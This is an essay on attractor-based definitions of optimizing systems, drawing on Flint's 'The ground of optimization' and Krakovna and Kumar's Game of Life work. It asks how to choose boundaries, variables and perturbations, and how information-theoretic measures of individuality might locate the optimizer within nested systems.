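# Which part is the optimizer? Attractor definitions of optimization applied to systems within systems

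## Optimizing systems and the question their parts raise

Under one definition, an optimizing system moves from many different starting states to the same small set of states, and returns to them after being disturbed. A room with a thermostat is a simple example. The thermostat measures the air temperature, compares it with a setpoint (the target temperature) of 20 °C, and opens or closes a heating valve according to the difference. If someone leaves a window open for ten minutes, the room cools, the valve opens wider, and after a while the room is back at 20 °C.

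The valve can behave similarly on its own. Suppose it has a positioner, a small motor with a sensor that compares the valve's actual opening with the target opening set by the thermostat. If someone twists the valve by hand, the motor turns it back. So the valve, like the room around it, reaches one state from many and recovers when disturbed. But the room returns to a temperature, while the valve returns to the thermostat's latest target opening, which on a mild day may be nearly shut. Both seem to fit the definition, and it isn't obvious which of them, if either, is "the optimizer".

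### Flint's definition

A much-discussed version of the definition comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety theory concerned with what agents and goals are. Flint wanted to know what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has in common with a team of people building a house. His answer is that both are physical systems which tend to move from a large set of configurations into a small one, and which keep tending towards the same small set when something disturbs them on the way. The definition has four elements:

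- The **configuration space** is the set of all states the system can be in, once someone has chosen its boundary and its variables.
- The **target set** (Flint's "target configuration set") is the small set of states towards which the system tends to move.
- The **basin of attraction** is the larger set of starting states from which it gets there.
- A **perturbation** is a change that something outside the dynamics under study makes to the state.

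For the house, Flint imagines a sealed chamber that holds the builders, their food and beds, a power source, materials, a blueprint and suitable incentives. The configuration space is every way of arranging all that matter. The target set is the arrangements with a house that matches the blueprint, and the basin is the arrangements with viable builders and usable materials. If an intruder takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day, and the house is only delayed. Every basin has a boundary, and this system crosses it if the intruder scrambles the atoms so thoroughly that no builders are left.

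A table of moving billiard balls fails the test. The balls do come to rest, but if someone moves one mid-roll, they come to rest in a different arrangement because nothing corrects for the change.

Flint treats whatever does the optimizing and whatever undergoes it as a single system and looks only at how that system behaves. None of the four elements is an agent, mind or engine, and he rejects the demand for an "optimizer" inside the system.

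### A program for the square root of two

Flint's first worked example is a few lines of Python that find √2 by gradient descent, the method of repeatedly stepping downhill on a function. The function is $f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2$, which is zero at √2 and positive nearby. Its slope is $4x(x^2 - 2)$. The program holds a current estimate $x$, and on each pass through its loop it replaces the estimate by

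$$x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2).$$

It stops when the slope is smaller than $10^{-8}$ in size. At the starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, and the one after that is about 1.008. Close to the answer, each pass removes about 1.6% of the remaining error, and the run takes roughly 1,300 passes.

Suppose someone attaches a debugger while the loop is running and overwrites the estimate with 5. The slope there is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, then about 4.20, and so on back down to √2. The final estimates of the interrupted and uninterrupted runs agree to eight decimal places, because each pass computes the slope from the current estimate alone and the program keeps no record of earlier ones.

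The loop does not correct errors in most of the program's other contents. For example, it never recomputes the step size of 0.001, so a wrong value stays wrong for the rest of the run. The table gives some cases.

| What someone overwrites in mid-run | New value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the estimate | 5 | returns to √2 |
| the estimate | −3 | settles at −√2 |
| the estimate | 0 | slope is zero, so the program stops at once with 0 |
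| the estimate | 23 | each step overshoots further, until the number overflows |
| the step size | 0 | the estimate freezes and the loop never ends |
| the step size | −0.001 | the estimate moves away from √2, down to 0 or up without limit |
| the 2 in the slope formula | 3 | settles at √3, about 1.732 |

Overwriting a variable is sometimes harmless. The program also stores the value of $f(x)$, but no later line reads it, so overwriting it changes nothing. A wrong value for the slope does damage for only one pass, unless it is small enough to trigger the stop. Flint's general point still holds. Overwriting a variable while ordinary code is running usually has no effect, crashes the program or produces a wrong answer, and the program seldom recovers.

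The table also shows that not every starting estimate leads to √2, although Flint allows any number. A negative start close to zero leads to −√2, a start at zero stays there, and anything beyond about ±22.4 runs off to infinity. *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the basin of a local optimum is the set of all starting points from which local search (always moving to the best neighbouring solution) ends at that optimum. Applied to gradient descent, this definition gives the square-root program one basin for √2 and another for −√2. The two basins interleave near the edges, where a start at 20 overshoots zero once and ends at −√2, while a start at 22 overshoots twice and ends at √2. The program is still an optimizing system with a large basin and a tiny target set, but someone has to decide whether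 −√2 belongs in the target set, because the program's behaviour doesn't settle that.

### Robustness, duality, retargetability

Flint proposes three ways of comparing optimizing systems.

A system's *robustness* is the range of perturbations, in kind and size, that it can withstand and still reach its target set. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even after a shove, but a barrier built across the slope will stop it. Adding a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system robust to the barrier too, because the robot can lift the ball over it. The system with the robot is therefore more robust, but the robot also adds new weak points. Flipping a single bit in its memory may stop it, whereas hardly any microscopic change will stop a ball from rolling downhill.

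*Duality* is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint's main example is a robot that moves a vase to a chosen spot. If someone shifts the vase or puts a chair in the way, the robot can still finish the job, but if someone cuts one of the robot's wires, it may not. This difference fits the intuition that the robot optimizes and the vase is optimized. It might also suggest a test, in which the optimizer is the part that breaks the system when damaged.

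Duality isn't a reliable test of whether a system contains something like an AI. A reader of Flint's essay objected that a well-built AI should survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk, and ideally even small bugs in its own code, and would still be the thing doing the optimizing. Flint agreed, and replied that present systems are brittle to such damage because they rely on computing hardware that their surroundings rarely disturb.

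*Retargetability* is whether a small change gives the system a different target set while it remains an optimizing system. The robot is highly retargetable because its destination is stored in a few memory registers, and changing those makes it move the vase somewhere else just as reliably. The ball in the valley has low retargetability because no microscopic change will make it roll to a different place. The square-root program is like the robot, since changing a 2 to a 3 was enough to give it a different target.

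The result for a tree is very different from that for a robot. Flint considers a sealed cube of space, 100 metres on a side, containing fertile soil, air and one tree. The target set is the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. These include many crown shapes but are a minute fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. The basin ranges from a seed in the ground to a nearly grown tree. The system is robust in that someone can move the soil about, strip leaves or saw off a branch, and the tree will still grow to full size, though in a different shape. Many species will even sprout again from the stump.

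The tree lacks duality. Natural selection may explain why the tree exists, but it is not a physical part of the cube and does not drive this tree's growth. DNA seems a better candidate for the optimizer, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and damage to it can disable the tree. But every cell has its own copy, and altering a few makes little difference to the whole. DNA also does nothing without the cell that builds proteins from it and the roots and leaves that supply energy and water. The tree falls between the ball and the robot in retargetability because changing the shape of its leaves would require editing the genome in all the cells at once.

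The tree shows that a system can be extremely good at reaching its target set without containing anything like a robot or a planner. It may still have some division of labour, though. Another reader pointed out that trees grow towards light and water and drop their leaves when the season changes, which looks like some form of modelling and decision, even if no single organ is responsible.

### What the definition adds to "attractor"

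Much of this predates Flint's essay, as Flint acknowledges. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time according to a rule, has long used the word *attractor* for a set of states towards which a system tends from a wide range of starting points. The Santa Fe Institute's entry on *basin of attraction* defines the basin as all the values of a system's variables that make it tend towards a given attractor, and compares it to a drainage basin, where surface water flows to the lowest point. The theory calls a target set with one member, such as √2, a fixed-point attractor.

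In his account of the connection, he mistakenly gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a closed loop of states into which a system settles. A limit cycle would draw the satellite back after a push. Elsewhere in the same essay he correctly says that a satellite pushed out of its orbit follows a new one, and he counts it as a system that does not optimize.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose review of the essay won a prize in the forum LessWrong's *2020 Review*, thinks the definition is not especially novel. She considers the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a push will still move to the target set. Flint had wondered whether the theory covers systems that converge along some dimensions and not others, and Kosoy answers that this is a routine case. She thinks the essay leaves out learning. Unlike a ball in a valley, an agent can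 steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

Kosoy is right about the mathematics, but the clause is not redundant if the configuration space is narrow. If the estimate is the only variable in the square-root program's configuration space, overwriting it with 5 is a move within the basin, so recovery follows trivially. Overwriting the step size is not a move within that space, because it changes the rule that updates the estimate, and whether the system recovers is a separate fact. If the space is widened to the computer's whole memory, the step size becomes another variable and the clause is redundant again.

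Others accept the overlap with attractors. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, reports that there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system. It counts attractors as optimizers, even very simple and unimpressive ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class among them. That breadth seems acceptable in a definition anyone can test, though passing the test is not much of a distinction when even a ball passes.

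### Edge and level

One question is where the system ends. Flint insists that an analysis of gradient descent should include the physical computer, down to its atoms, so that nobody mistakes an inert part for a complete system. But the square-root example is easiest to follow when a single number is treated as the whole configuration space. Anyone analyzing the heated room has to decide whether the boiler belongs to the system, and whether a person who keeps opening the window is part of it or a source of perturbations.

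The other question is which level to call the "optimizer" when both the whole and a part of it qualify. The word already has competing uses. The mathematical paper *Generalized Optimization* (2021) defines an optimizer as a continuous function that serves as an update rule. In the square-root program, that would be one formula, not the computer or the estimate. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word for systems that search through possible plans or similar options according to some objective, so a system does not qualify just because its behaviour happens to maximize an objective. A simple thermostat doesn't search, so by this definition the heated room contains no optimizer, even though its temperature reliably returns to 20 °C.

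People infer a system's goal from its behaviour by watching which states it returns to. In the heated room, the inferred goal is a temperature at one level and a valve position at another. An observer who picks the wrong level can describe the behaviour accurately and still mispredict what the system will do when conditions change.

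## Choosing the boundary, the variables and the perturbations

Before testing the heated room or its valve, an analyst has to decide which matter belongs to the system, which variables describe it, how to measure the size of a set of states, how long to watch, and where the energy comes from. Each decision can change the result even if the hardware stays the same.

### Five decisions

Flint asks for a physically closed system, because an open boundary may enclose only an inert part. A wall thermometer warmed by someone's hand returns to 20 °C only because the surrounding air is at 20 °C, and the thermometer does nothing to keep the air at that temperature. A closed system containing the heated room must also include the boiler, its fuel and enough outdoor air to absorb the heat that leaks out.

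We could describe all this matter by the air temperature alone, by the temperature and the valve's opening, or by the position and speed of every atom. Too few variables make prediction impossible. On a winter day, a room at 18 °C will warm up if the valve is wide open and cool if it is shut, but a description by temperature alone treats both cases as the same state.

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin. In a reply to a reader, he suggested comparing the two sizes to get a degree of optimization. A rock that stays wherever someone puts it scores zero, since every position is a target and the two sets are equally large. But even for the square-root program, the comparison depends on how the analyst measures size, and nothing in the program favours one measure over another. The program reaches √2 or −√2 from any starting estimate whose absolute value is between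 about $1.25 \times 10^{-9}$ and 22.4. Smaller estimates trigger the stopping rule at once. Measured by length on the number line, the successful starts make up roughly one part in $10^{307}$ of the range that a standard 64-bit floating-point number can cover. If the analyst instead counts floating-point numbers, which crowd together near zero, the successful starts are about 1.7% of the total.

The time horizon needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. A minute after someone opens the window is too soon to see the room recover. But if someone seals the room and waits long enough, the fuel will run out, the materials will decay and everything will end up as a uniform gas. Flint doesn't regard this as a serious problem, because physicists and computer scientists routinely study steady states that won't last for ever. He suggests saying that, up to some time $T$, a system tends towards its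 target set.

A reader of Flint's essay pointed out that a program can minimize a function without gradually improving an estimate. It can work out the derivative with algebra and solve for the point where the derivative is zero. If someone overwrites an intermediate result, the program returns a wrong answer, so it fails Flint's test even though it finds a true minimum when undisturbed.

Flint also suggests assuming that power arrives from outside and judging the system on that condition. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the system be closed. His tree grows in a sealed cube with soil and air, but he mentions no source of light. If the analyst puts a lamp and a battery in the cube, the system is closed, but battery life limits the time horizon. If sunlight comes through the wall, the tree can grow for much longer, but the system is open. Either choice works if the analyst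 states it.

### Why a closed system needs a coarse description

Closure has a less obvious drawback. Physics appears to be reversible, at least to a very good approximation, meaning that two different states never lead to the same next state. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), a forum post, recommends studying simple model worlds that share this property. The discussion below the post includes the claim that long-term optimization is impossible in a world with finitely many states and a reversible rule.

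Such a rule only shuffles the states, so a thousand different starting states lead to a thousand different states at every later step and can never collapse into a target set of ten. Every history also eventually returns to its starting state, so a system that starts outside the target set may enter it but can't stay there for ever. Liouville's theorem is the counterpart for continuous variables in classical mechanics, where a region of states keeps its volume as it moves.

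The air temperature still returns to 20 °C because the description includes only that one number. The differences between the starting states remain in the motion of molecules in the walls and the outdoor air.

Another reader of Flint's essay made a related point about a sealed box of dirt, air and fungal spores. Growing a mushroom increases the entropy in the box, so many more arrangements of its atoms contain the grown mushroom than contain the dirt with its nutrients unused. If states are counted atom by atom, the target set is larger than the set of starting states, and the mushroom fails the definition. It passes only if states are described in terms of mushrooms and dirt, leaving out most of the molecular detail. Flint excludes the universe as a whole on similar grounds, since nearly all of its possible configurations are already close to maximum entropy.

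Two of Flint's demands are therefore hard to satisfy together. A boundary wide enough to close the system encloses the places where the lost differences go, so the analyst has to discard most of the variables to find a small target set. Grounding the analysis in atoms is good advice for deciding what is inside the boundary, but it can't settle which variables to keep.

### Testing a part that isn't closed

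A part that does anything for the whole is never closed. The valve needs electricity and a signal from the thermostat, and it would be useless if hot water couldn't pass through it. A part can be closed for a while if it is out of reach. One reader imagined two planets, 20 light-years from Earth, that will collide in less than 20 years. Nothing that happens on Earth can affect the collision, so an analyst can treat the planets as a separate system until then, but they also contribute nothing to what happens on Earth in that time.

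The difficulty with an open part is easy to write down. Let $x_t$ be the part's state at time $t$ and $u_t$ the input it receives from its surroundings. Its next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

The part's next state depends on its inputs as well as its present state, so the part has no basin of attraction until someone specifies those inputs. There are at least three ways to specify them.

- **Hold the inputs fixed.** The analyst disconnects the thermostat and sends the valve a constant signal for 40% open. Someone twists the valve, and it returns to 40%. This is a clean result, but the target came in with the signal, and a signal for 10% would have given a different one. The test also removes any feedback from the room.
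- **Let the inputs range over a context set.** The analyst chooses a range of surroundings and places the part in each of them. The part passes if it leads to the target set every time. The result depends heavily on which surroundings are in the range.
- **Leave the part in place and watch only its own variables.** Suppose someone holds the valve shut for an hour and then lets go. It opens wider than before, because the room has cooled, and then gradually closes again. In steady weather it ends up where it began, but if a cold front has arrived it settles somewhere else. An observer who sees only the valve can't tell whether it failed to recover or received a new target.

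The three tests can give different results for the same valve. With a fixed signal, the valve has an obvious target. If the signal varies across the context set, no single opening counts as the target, but "the opening that matches the signal" does. The valve may seem to have no target if we watch it in place over a winter.

### Patterns, contexts and masks

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) gives the context-set test an exact form in the Game of Life, which John Horton Conway devised in 1970. The game is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change together according to a fixed rule. Its initial state determines everything that follows (Wikipedia, *Conway's Game of Life*). Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three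 are.

The grid has no built-in line between an agent and its environment, because both consist of cells. In a deterministic world with no such line, it isn't even clear what it means to ask how the same agent would have behaved somewhere else. Krakovna and Kumar make the question meaningful with four definitions:

- A **pattern** is a state of the whole infinite grid, that is, a function that assigns true (alive) or false (dead) to every cell. The agent $p$ is a pattern with finitely many live cells.
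- A **context** $c$ is also a pattern, and represents the surroundings.
- A **mask** $m$ is a third pattern, which marks the cells where the agent will replace whatever the context contained.
- **Instantiation** combines them into a single starting board:

$$c_m(p)(i,j) = \begin{cases} p(i,j) & \text{if } m(i,j) \text{ is true,} \\ c(i,j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Unless someone specifies another mask, it covers the agent's live cells and every cell that touches one of them. Their main example is an eater, a stationary pattern that can absorb certain moving patterns and return to its own shape. The commonest eater has seven live cells:

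```
O O . .
O . O .
. . O .
. . O O
```

The standard mask for this eater covers its seven live cells and a border of 21 dead ones, 28 cells in all. Instantiation copies those 28 cells onto the context and leaves the rest of the context unchanged.

The target set is a set $P$ of board states, which Krakovna and Kumar call a property. A run of the automaton *achieves* $P$ if the board is in $P$ at some step. The surroundings to test form a context set $C$. The pattern $p$ is **robust for $P$ within $C$** if and only if, for every context $c$ in $C$, the run that starts from $c(p)$ achieves $P$. In symbols,

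$$\text{for all } c \in C \text{ there is an } n \ge 0 \text{ such that } \mathrm{step}^n(c(p)) \in P,$$

where $\mathrm{step}^n$ means applying the rule $n$ times. The **basin of attraction** of $p$ for $P$ is the largest context set within which $p$ is robust for $P$.

For the eater, $P$ contains one state, the board with only the eater on it. The context set contains boards with gliders heading for the eater. A glider is a five-cell pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. When it arrives, the eater destroys it and recovers, and the board reaches $P$.

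Readers found that the example was too broad, because an eater absorbs only gliders on a particular diagonal. But a pattern called Eater 2 handles four adjacent diagonals, and staggered copies of another eater can form a wall across many diagonals, though the wall fails if two gliders follow each other too closely on one diagonal.

The basin is larger than Krakovna and Kumar first wrote, because many small groups of cells die out without help. A lone live cell far from the eater disappears at the next step, so a board with such a cell is in the eater's basin even though the eater did nothing to clear it. The definition doesn't require a comparison with what would have happened without the eater. For the same reason, Krakovna and Kumar stopped counting the empty board as an optimizing system. The empty board absorbs stray cells in this way, but every finite pattern does too, so the label would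 apply to everything.

The eater also depends on the irreversibility of Life's rule, a feature that physics seems to lack. Because the rule is irreversible, gliders can vanish without trace, and even a complete description of the board can have an attractor. This eater couldn't exist under a reversible rule. Each board would then have only one predecessor, and the board with only the eater is already its own predecessor, so no board with a glider on it could lead to it.

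### What the Life definitions leave open

The mask sets the boundary only at the start. Krakovna and Kumar confirmed this when a reader asked whether the mask follows a glider as it moves. After instantiation produces the starting board, the mask is not used again, and finding the agent later would require another operation. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to test a part, because $P$ is a set of states of the whole board. The test therefore establishes what happens to the board when it contains the part, not what happens to the part itself. An analyst can get round this by choosing a $P$ that constrains only some cells, such as all boards with an intact eater in the original place. But this assumes that the part stays put, and a glider soon leaves its original 5-by-5 patch, as a robot would.

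The word "achieves" leaves another gap, because a run achieves $P$ even if it passes through $P$ once and never returns. A cooling room passes through 20 °C in this way on its way to 5 °C. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter option, in which a run *fixes* $P$ if the board is in $P$ at every step after some point. They note that achieving and fixing $P$ are equivalent when $P$ is stable, meaning that a board in $P$ always stays in $P$.

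The difference matters for their definition of a **minimal property**, the smallest $P$ for which a pattern is robust within a given context set. They connect this with the simplest goal an observer could attribute to the pattern from its behaviour. Suppose every context has a single glider on the right diagonal, at least ten cells from the eater. Each run eventually reaches the board with the eater alone, but first it passes through the board where the glider is nine cells away and in a particular one of its four phases. Both boards give a $P$ with one member, so the definition doesn't distinguish between the goals "clear the board" and "have a glider nine cells away". If the run has to stay in $P$ once it gets there, only "clear the board" qualifies.

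Krakovna and Kumar deliberately leave "size" undefined. Finding the largest context set doesn't require a measure of size, because it is the set of all contexts in which the run achieves $P$. But finding the smallest property and comparing optimizing systems both require one. The two consider counting the patterns in a set, averaging the patterns' live-cell counts or the areas of their smallest enclosing rectangles, and using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. They find none of these clearly correct. A reader proposed the logarithm of the number of states, which would bring the definition close to entropy in statistical physics.

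Flint imagines a perturbation as someone reaching into a system while it is running. Krakovna and Kumar instead put the perturbation into the starting board, for example as a glider that will hit the eater after a hundred steps. The perturbation then follows the same rule as the rest of the board, but this approach can't represent every intervention. For example, it can't bring a single cell to life in the middle of an empty region, because the rule requires three live neighbours.

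The choice of perturbations can also change whether a system counts as an optimizer. Krakovna and Kumar list the block, a stationary square of four live cells in the Game of Life, as a non-optimizing system. But if any one of its cells is deleted, the block re-forms at the next step. If single-cell deletions are the only perturbations considered, the block is an optimizing system, since all four damaged states lead back to the intact one. Adding a live cell next to the block, however, can destroy it. One reader reported in the discussion that nobody knew whether any pattern in Life can recover from every possible single-cell change.

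### The satellite

The same problem arises with a satellite. Flint describes an orbit both as a non-example of optimization and as a limit cycle. These descriptions conflict, but both can be true if the first refers to a bare satellite and the second to a satellite with thrusters and a program that corrects its course.

A commenter on Flint's essay went further and changed the target. Air drag slows a satellite in low orbit until it falls, so if the target set is "scorched wreckage on the ground", the satellite moves towards it much as a ball rolls into a valley. With this target, drag is part of the system and the thrusters are a perturbation, the reverse of their roles when the target is the original orbit.

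| Target set | Inside the system | Perturbations | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original orbit | satellite, Earth's gravity | a push | no |
| the original orbit | satellite, gravity, thrusters with their controller | a push, air drag | yes, while the fuel lasts |
| wreckage on the ground | satellite, gravity, air drag | a push, the thrusters | yes, for low orbits over a long enough time |

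The last row needs its qualification because how long an unpowered satellite stays up depends on its altitude. A satellite below about 600 kilometres usually comes down within several years, while one above 1,000 kilometres may stay up for a thousand years or more. Over a ten-year horizon, only the lower one has wreckage as its target set.

The commenter applied the same treatment to billiard balls. On a table with pockets and no friction, the balls would keep moving until nearly all had dropped into a pocket, so the commenter suggested treating friction as a perturbation and the table as an optimizing system that never finishes. This seems to go too far, since the same reasoning would make a car with no engine an optimizing system for reaching Paris, with the missing engine as the perturbation. A perturbation that acts all the time and usually prevents the outcome is better evidence that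 the system isn't robust.

Flint's conclusion that the bottle cap is not an optimizer has a similar weakness, because it relies on a basin that contains only states with the water already inside the bottle.

The size of a perturbation is as hard to define as the size of a set. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change that can stop a very capable AI system, while shifting several tonnes of soil around a tree may make no difference. A reader argued that an interesting measure of a perturbation's size requires already knowing which subsystems are optimizing. If so, using robustness to identify the optimizer is circular, at least when the test relies on comparing "small" and "large" disturbances. Physical measures, such as the number of atoms moved or bits flipped, avoid this circularity but wrongly rank shifting the soil as more important than flicking the switch.

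### Variables that always reset to zero

The freedom to choose variables can be abused. One reader of Flint's essay imagined adding dummy variables to any system's configuration space, with a rule that sets them all to zero after each step. The basin then includes every combination of starting values for the dummies, but the target set is no larger because the dummies are always zero by the time the system reaches it.

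Suppose the original system has a basin of $B$ states and a target set of $A$ states, and someone adds $k$ dummy variables that can each be 0 or 1. The ratio of basin to target changes from

$$\frac{B}{A} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{2^k B}{A}.$$

Adding twenty binary dummy variables makes the ratio about a million times larger, though the only new thing the system does is erase twenty bits. The reader's more realistic case was a program that repeatedly sets one variable to 0. The program brings 256 states to one if the variable has 8 bits and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ states to one if it has 64, although the task is no harder in any ordinary sense.

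Dummies also occur naturally. Another reader pointed to a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution of heat. If the variables are a million temperature readings along the bar, the basin is enormous and the target set is comparatively tiny, but hardly anyone would call the bar a powerful optimizer.

The proposed remedy was to apply Occam's razor and choose the configuration space with the simplest description. This removes dummy variables added for no reason, because each makes the description longer without helping to predict the original variables. The reader who proposed it doubted that it would fully solve the problem, since two people may disagree about what is simple. Kolmogorov complexity partly addresses such disagreement, because changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, whatever the object.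 The reader hoped for a similar guarantee for optimizing systems but suspected that there might not be one. The reader also suggested considering how many other optimizing systems share the same target set, so that an easy target such as "all zeros" would earn less credit.

Simplicity also works less well on the metal bar than on the artificial dummies. The million readings are real, and predicting whether the bar will crack may require many of them, while predicting how much it will heat the room requires only the average. Each purpose justifies a different configuration space, and neither space includes unneeded variables. Other researchers try to compute the boundary from the dynamics instead of leaving it to the analyst.

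The objection also applies to comparisons between wholes and parts. Suppose the room temperature and the valve's opening can each take 100 distinguishable values, and in steady weather both settle to a single value from any starting value. The valve alone, under a fixed signal, goes from 100 possible states to one, while the room and valve together go from 10,000 to one. The pair has a higher ratio even if the valve has no effect on the room, because the ratios of independent parts multiply. Any part that settles reliably acts like a dummy variable when it is added to the description. A larger ratio for the room is therefore not evidence that the room, rather than the valve, is the optimizer.

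## Finding boundaries from the dynamics

If the dynamics of a heated room determined its boundary, analysts could no longer disagree about whether the boiler is part of the system. Most attempts to compute boundaries come from biology, where the obvious boundaries are unreliable. A human body contains about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes, and a virus can't copy itself without a host cell's machinery. In *The information theory of individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) treat a cell membrane as one way for a living thing to hold together, rather than what makes it an individual. They want a method that would work for a visitor to an unfamiliar planet who has measurements but almost no idea what kind of life to expect.

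### How well a part predicts itself

A reader of Flint's essay suggested this theory as a way to separate what optimizes from what is optimized. Its basic idea is that an individual carries information, in Claude Shannon's sense, from its past into its future. The entropy $H(X)$ of a variable $X$ is the uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ is how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is that reduction when $Z$ is already known.

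Let $S_n$ be the state of the part at step $n$ and $E_n$ the state of its surroundings. The theory has three main measures:

- **Organismal individuality**, $A^* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n)$, is how well the part's present state predicts its next one.
- **Colonial individuality**, $A = I(S_{n+1}; S_n \mid E_n)$, is how much the part's state adds to the prediction for an observer who already knows the surroundings.
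- **Environmental determination**, $nC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n \mid S_n)$, is how much the surroundings add for an observer who already knows the part.

A part with an $nC$ of zero is "informationally closed". This is weaker than physical closure, because the surroundings may still act on the part as long as the part's state already predicts their influence.

Krakauer and colleagues try the measures on a model in which the part and its surroundings can each be in state +1 or −1. If we leave out a constant bias term, the part's next state is +1 with probability

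$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\alpha s + \beta e + \gamma s e)}},$$

where $s$ and $e$ are the present states of the part and the surroundings. The parameter $\alpha$ makes the part repeat its own state, $\beta$ makes it copy the surroundings, and $\gamma$ makes it respond to whether the two match. Setting one parameter to 2 and the others to 0 makes the part follow that rule 98.2% of the time. Suppose the surroundings are either random, with a fresh coin toss at every step, or persistent, keeping their last state 98.2% of the time. In the long run, the measures have these values in bits:

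| The part's rule | Surroundings | $A^*$ | $A$ | $nC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| repeat its own last state | random | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0 |
| copy the surroundings | random | 0 | 0 | 0.870 |
| +1 if part and surroundings match, −1 if they differ | random | 0 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| copy the surroundings | persistent | 0.705 | 0 | 0.165 |

The 0.870 figure is the one bit of a fair coin minus the 0.130 bits of uncertainty from the 1.8% error rate. A part that repeats itself scores well on both measures of individuality, as it should. Under the matching rule, neither the part nor its surroundings can predict the next state alone, but together they predict it almost perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues associate this pattern with microbes, which regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings.

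A part that copies persistent surroundings is the troublesome case. Its current state has no effect on its next one, yet $A^*$ is 0.705, because the surroundings change slowly and the part usually stays in the same state. Krakauer and colleagues interpret a high $A^*$ with a low $A$ and $nC$ as adaptation, in which the part has internalized the regularities of its surroundings. But a wall thermometer in a room that warms and cools slowly produces the same pattern.

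They explain such differences by splitting the information about the part's next state into four amounts: information found only in the part, only in the surroundings, in each of them separately, and only in the two combined. $A^*$ includes the third amount and $A$ leaves it out. All of the copying part's 0.705 bits are of this third kind. Researchers still dispute how to calculate the four amounts in general, though in these simple cases only one answer is possible.

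### Larger parts never score lower

To find a boundary, an analyst would compare the scores of candidate parts. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are $2^n - 2$ ways to divide $n$ variables into a part and its surroundings. That is 1,022 ways for ten variables and more than a billion for thirty.

$A^*$ and $A$ never fall when a part gains a variable, so the whole system always scores at least as high as any of its parts. This is a worse problem for the search than the number of candidates. In the persistent case, $A^*$ is 0.705 for the copying part, 0.870 for the surroundings, and 0.960 for the two together. Similarly, adding variables that reliably settle inflates the ratio of basin to target set.

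Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that a precise boundary would require a penalty on size. They don't propose a penalty, because they intended the theory to identify many boundaries rather than the single best partition. They expect individuality to come in degrees and to nest, as organelles do in cells and cells do in bodies.

Some later work uses a stricter rule. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does, and adding any other species makes the prediction worse. Adding a species can't lower $A^*$, so the rule needs a different measure of predictability or a penalty for size.

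A computed boundary may also be short-lived. *Community First Theory* applies related measures to *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism. Soon after division, 97% of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, with eight cells in the community, 27% had become informationally closed. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

The theory also requires the analyst to choose a context set. *Which Structures Carry Information?* (2024) notes that the measures require joint probabilities for the states of the part and its surroundings at different times. An analyst who records a thermostat during a mild week will estimate different probabilities from one who records it during a cold snap, and may find a different boundary.

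Identical parts are a problem for a related theory in *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), which uses Kolmogorov complexity to find individuals in cellular automata. Two exact copies, such as two gliders in the same phase, have the same information content, so it can't be used to distinguish them. The paper proposes intervening on the patterns and measuring how much information they share under those interventions. As the analyst varies a parameter $k$, individuals appear, split and merge, and a split that persists over a wide range of $k$ indicates a higher degree of individuality. The method still yields a family of boundaries, but the analyst can see which ones depend on a precise choice of $k$.

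### Memory and convergence

A high $A^*$ is not evidence that a part has a target set. Flint's rock, which scores zero for optimization, has the highest possible $A^*$ because it never moves by itself. If it is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places, its $A^*$ is 10 bits. An optimizing system, by contrast, loses information about where it started. Among runs of the square-root program that reach √2, the mutual information between the first and last estimates is close to zero, even though each estimate fully determines the next.

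The conflict is easiest to see in a controller that has to work against noise. Suppose the heating removes a fixed share of the room's deviation from 20 °C every minute, while draughts add normally distributed random changes. If a fraction $a$ of the deviation remains after a minute, then for the room's temperature

$$A^* = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - a^2).$$

Weak heating that removes 10% of the deviation each minute gives a score of 1.2 bits, while heating that removes 90% gives 0.007 bits. Better control lowers the score because the current temperature depends less on the temperature a minute ago. This is consistent with Krakauer and colleagues, who treat homeostasis, the correction of deviations in an organism's internal state, as a separate "robustness requirement" on whatever mechanism produces the data.

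The measures also can't identify which states are the targets. Mutual information depends on the pattern of states, not on their labels. Subtracting 5 °C from every reading in the record leaves all the scores the same but moves the apparent target from 20 °C to 15 °C.

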